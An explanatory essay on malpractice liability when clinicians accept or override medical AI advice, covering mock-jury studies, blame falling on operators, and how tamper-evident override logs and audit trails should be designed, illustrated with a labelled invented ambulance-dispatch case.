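The team's second study of the brain bleed case, published in March 2026, tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. The AI had flagged the scan, but the radiologist still reported no bleed. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it both before and after, 74 of 140 (53%) did so.

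The second reading didn't help this patient, who received the same wrong report. It presumably persuaded participants that the radiologist had exercised independent judgement. The study can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming a view before seeing the AI's result. A third version, with two readings after the AI's result, would help separate them.

These participants judged alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. But lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can still affect settlements.

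### Rejecting advice about treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an older experiment on a choice of treatment. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

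In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
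|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip on a seven-point scale.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, the penalty for going against the AI was 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023, it was 0.42 points among Americans. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty looks about a third as large. Differences in wording and recruitment may explain part of the change.

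A doctor can only choose whether to follow the AI's recommendation. When it recommended the standard dose, all four groups thought better of a doctor who accepted it than one who rejected it. When it recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting earned similar ratings in the later experiment. So the pressure to agree was strongest when the AI supported ordinary care, which is usually unwise to reject anyway. The radiology results are more worrying because a radiologist deciding whether a bleed is present cannot point to a standard treatment in defence.

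### How blame can make agreement the safer choice

Suppose an AI flags a bleed on a scan, but the radiologist sees none. Missing a real bleed may lead to treatment with a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleed worse, and reporting a false one may deny a stroke patient the same drug. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the two mistakes are equally harmful and equally likely to lead to a lawsuit.

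A radiologist who considers only the patient should follow the AI if it is more than 50% likely to be right. One who considers only the lawsuit needs the chance of losing it. From the mock juries, take 75% for wrongly overriding the AI and 50% for making the same mistake as the AI. If *q* is the probability that the AI is right, the two risks are:

*risk from overriding = q × 75%*

*risk from agreeing = (1 − q) × 50%*

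The legal risks of agreeing with the AI and overriding it are equal when *q*, the probability that the AI is right, is 40%. Above that, agreeing is safer, so even a radiologist who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong would be legally safer agreeing with it. If false alarms were only a fifth as likely to lead to a lawsuit, the threshold would fall to about 12%.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result would reduce this pressure. The chance of losing after a wrong override would fall from 75% to 53%, and the threshold would rise to about 49%, close to the 50% that is best for the patient. These figures are rough, partly because the 50% comes from a case in which doctor and AI both missed a bleed, and participants might judge a shared false alarm differently.

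In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared that a patient might die while the record showed a high risk score and no response. Neither study measured whether these fears changed decisions. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety when doctors are afraid to disagree with the AI.

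A hospital could remove the pressure that override records put on staff by not recording disagreements with the software, but it would then have no way to find out whether the software or the staff were making the mistakes. It would also lose evidence that might clear someone of blame.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

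One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. At first the press blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them poor information and the managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

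The person closest to an accident sometimes escapes blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician entered certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault, and that the technicians could not have known about it. It is easier to blame the right party when investigators establish early what the operator could see.

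English law tends to direct claims towards clinicians, who risk becoming "liability sinks" (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*). A patient who sues a software company must identify and prove a defect, which is difficult and expensive. Suing over a doctor's negligence is easier. The hospital pays as the employer, but the patient usually has to show first that the doctor was at fault, so the case focuses on the doctor. A patient can also sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but that takes more evidence.

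Insurance doesn't solve this. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit can harm clinicians personally and professionally even if they pay nothing, and that developers have little incentive to improve their software if somebody else is always liable for its mistakes.

Critics reply that someone must remain answerable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that AI creates no gap in responsibility, because the software is not a moral agent and every human involved still has obligations. Designers are responsible for how the system performs, and doctors for what they do with the information they have. An inquiry should ask which of them failed, though sometimes nobody did, as when a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

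This reply seems right and is compatible with Elish's argument, since Elish also accepts that people must be accountable. A radiologist who has the scan, the training and enough time should answer for failing to look at it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who approves a triage category without any means of checking it, and that operator should not have to answer for failing to check. An inquiry can distinguish the two cases only if the record shows what information, training and time each person had.

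### What the record should contain

NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England. Its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises hospitals to record which tools and versions they used, how staff considered the output, and why they followed or overrode it. It doesn't mention recording when the tool's advice appeared on the screen, which can matter just as much.

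| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which software gave the advice, so that investigators can test it |
| Inputs at that moment | Whether the software had wrong or missing information |
| Output as displayed | What the person could read, including colours, wording and anything hidden |
| Display time | Whether the advice came before the decision, and how long the person had to consider it |
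| Decision and its time | Whether the person followed the advice, and when the decision took effect |
| Decision-maker | Who made the decision, and so whom to interview |
| Reason | How the person explained the decision |
| Later edits | Who changed the record, when and how |

The override record needs a copy of the inputs, because a patient's record keeps changing. If the software gives its advice at 10:00 and a blood test result arrives at 10:05, an investigator who opens the patient's record the next day may wrongly assume that the software had the result. The override record should also include the output, even if the hospital has kept the model and the inputs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

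The stated reason is the weakest field in an override record, as hospitals' experience with drug alerts shows. The other fields record events, but the reason depends on what the person remembers and is willing to write. An investigator can still easily check a specific reason, such as "patient already had the test", against the rest of the record, but a reason like "clinical judgement" is hard to confirm or disprove.

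The record should also include advice that people followed. In the second Nairobi trial, a log of overrides alone would have included the 17 times clinical officers rejected bad advice but not the nine times they fully followed it. Such a log also exposes only those who disagree, because a doctor who follows bad advice leaves no entry. Logging both kinds of decision removes this reason to agree, but it doesn't remove the harsher judgement that jurors may make afterwards.

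### How append-only storage exposes tampering

After a death, someone may be tempted to change the record. Append-only storage lets software add entries but not alter or delete them. To correct a mistake, a user adds a new entry, and the old one stays.

An administrator with enough access might get round this, so the log needs a way to reveal changes. One method gives every entry a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 40 from "overridden" to "accepted", its recalculated hash will no longer match the one the program used for entry 41, and a simple check will find the mismatch.

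An administrator who changed entry 40 could hide the change by recalculating the hashes of that entry and every later one. To prevent this, the hospital can send its latest hash to an outside organisation every day. The altered log would then not match the hash that the organisation holds. The organisation doesn't need any patient data.

This method shows whether anyone has changed an entry since the hospital last sent out a hash. It can't show that the entry was true, or reveal an event the software never logged.

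### One invented death and two records of it

In this invented example, a man calls an ambulance dispatch centre because his wife feels sick and has pain in her jaw. The centre keeps a full record.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:14:10 | A dispatcher answers. Three of the five scheduled dispatchers are on duty, and four callers are waiting. |
| 02:15:31 | Version 4.2 of the model produces the alert "Possible heart attack" from a transcript that includes the jaw pain and sweating. A window for finding addresses covers the alert. |
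| 02:16:20 | The dispatcher sends an ambulance without lights and sirens. |
| 02:17:02 | The dispatcher closes the address window, and the alert becomes visible. |
| 02:17:04 | The telephone system connects the next caller. |
| 02:17:06 | The dispatcher closes the alert and chooses "other" as the reason. |
| 02:39:00 | The ambulance crew finds the woman in cardiac arrest and cannot revive her. |
| 05:10:00 | The dispatcher, who now knows about the death, adds a note that the pain had eased when the woman sat up. |

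A less careful centre would have kept only one line: "02:17:06, heart attack alert, overridden: other", with the dispatcher's name.

| Possible cause | Full record | "Overridden: other" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cleared for this call, because it gave a correct alert 49 seconds before the decision | Not cleared, because the alert was right but may have come too late |
| Display | Not cleared, because the alert was hidden for 91 seconds | Not cleared, because nobody knows when the alert became visible |
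| Staffing | Not cleared, because two dispatchers were missing and another call arrived within two seconds | Not cleared, because the entry contains nothing about workload |
| Dispatcher | Cleared of ignoring the alert when sending the ambulance, but not of everything | Not cleared, and apparently guilty of rejecting a correct warning |

The dispatcher chose a slow ambulance 42 seconds before the heart attack alert became visible. The short record names only the dispatcher and does not clear anyone. A family or newspaper that read it would probably conclude, wrongly, that the dispatcher saw the alert and sent the slow ambulance anyway.

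Given the full record, the dispatcher has to explain why they did not send a faster ambulance for jaw pain and sweating, which may have justified one without any alert, and why they did not upgrade the response after seeing the alert. The second failure is easier to understand because another caller came on the line two seconds later. The call recording would show whether the husband really said that the pain had eased.

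An investigator with only the short record could recover some of these facts from the recording, the staff rota and the telephone system. The address window would be much harder to discover, so the centre might retrain the dispatcher and leave the screen unchanged.

A fuller record doesn't always help the person who made the decision. If it had shown that the alert was visible from 02:15:31 and that no callers were waiting, the dispatcher would have looked worse than with the entry "other". Neither record can show whether a faster ambulance would have saved the woman, which is a medical question that a court would have to answer separately.

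### Audit trails as evidence

Electronic health records normally have an audit trail, a log of who opened or changed each part of the record and when. In a malpractice case, lawyers can compare this log with what the staff say happened. If a doctor claims to have checked a scan before overriding the AI, the log may show that the doctor never opened the scan. It can also support a doctor by showing that a test result arrived after the decision.

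The audit trail can also show when someone really wrote an entry. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered his patient Winifred Mellor in May 1998. That afternoon he added a false history of chest pain to her computer record and backdated it by months to make her death look natural. The software had stored the true time of each entry, and the police used those times as evidence against him.

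Most late entries are innocent, and most inquiries concern mistakes. In those inquiries, a greater danger is that the first evidence to emerge covers only the person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, as Elish recounts, television channels showed video of the safety driver glancing down, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off. They also noted that the driver failed to brake in time, so the fuller evidence didn't clear her, but it showed that she was not the only cause.

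Clinical cases involving AI are only beginning to appear in England. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. HSJ (2026) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026 about doctors' use of AI. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two.

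English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision, and whether that view has a logical basis. NHS Resolution notes that case law has not yet clarified how this applies to AI. A specific reason written at the time should help a doctor who overrode the AI under this test, because expert witnesses can then assess the decision and not just its outcome.

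### Hindsight and reasons written afterwards

People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained doctor for missing it. AI may make this worse. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a jury could see the scan with the missed abnormality already marked.

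An inquiry can reduce this bias by mixing the unmarked scan with 50 others and showing them all to 20 radiologists who know nothing about the case. If eight of them miss the abnormality, it is hard to argue that the first radiologist was careless, but the argument is stronger if all 20 find it.

The inquiry should also consider the false alerts. In Copenhagen, when the model raised an alert for a suspected cardiac arrest that the dispatcher had not recognised, it was right only about 3% of the time. An inquiry that begins with a death will examine one of the three correct alerts in every hundred, which will seem like a clear warning even though it looked the same to the dispatcher as the 97 false ones. The error rates that softened the mock jurors' judgements provide this context, and a hospital can calculate its own only if it has logged every alert.

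Hindsight also affects the people who write the record. A nurse who learns that a patient has died may sincerely remember having had a better reason than the recorded "other". Late entries should still be allowed, because dispatchers often have to write theirs after the call, but the system should store the time of writing and whether the writer already knew the outcome. In the invented case, the note from 05:10 deserves less weight than one from 02:20, unless the recording confirms the later note.

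### Who may read the log

A log detailed enough to clear a dispatcher of blame can also be used to monitor staff. It shows how many seconds each person looked at each alert and how often they disagreed with the alerts. If managers ranked staff on these figures, as Penda's managers in Nairobi did with unresolved warnings, staff would have another reason to accept bad advice.

One answer is to give managers pooled figures and to open named entries only for an incident, a complaint or a planned audit. The system should log each time someone opens a named entry. Individual results should not be hidden completely, because a prescriber who keeps dismissing valid kidney warnings may need help, and pooled figures would not identify them.

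Legal protection for safety reports can make it easier for staff to be honest. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps the reports that hospitals prepare for recognised safety organisations out of court, but it does not cover the patient's original medical record. A doctor who types "I always close this alert because it is usually wrong" into an override box may therefore have to explain the comment to a jury. The people who maintain the alert need to know this, and the same comment would normally stay confidential in a protected safety report.

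Hospitals should therefore give staff both an override record and a protected report. The override record, which the family could obtain, would hold the times, the advice, the decision and a reason specific to the patient. Staff would use the protected report for complaints about the software and for admissions, such as having stopped reading its alerts. A hospital might hide embarrassing facts by moving them into the protected report. To prevent this, the software should write the factual entries automatically, so that nobody can choose where they go.
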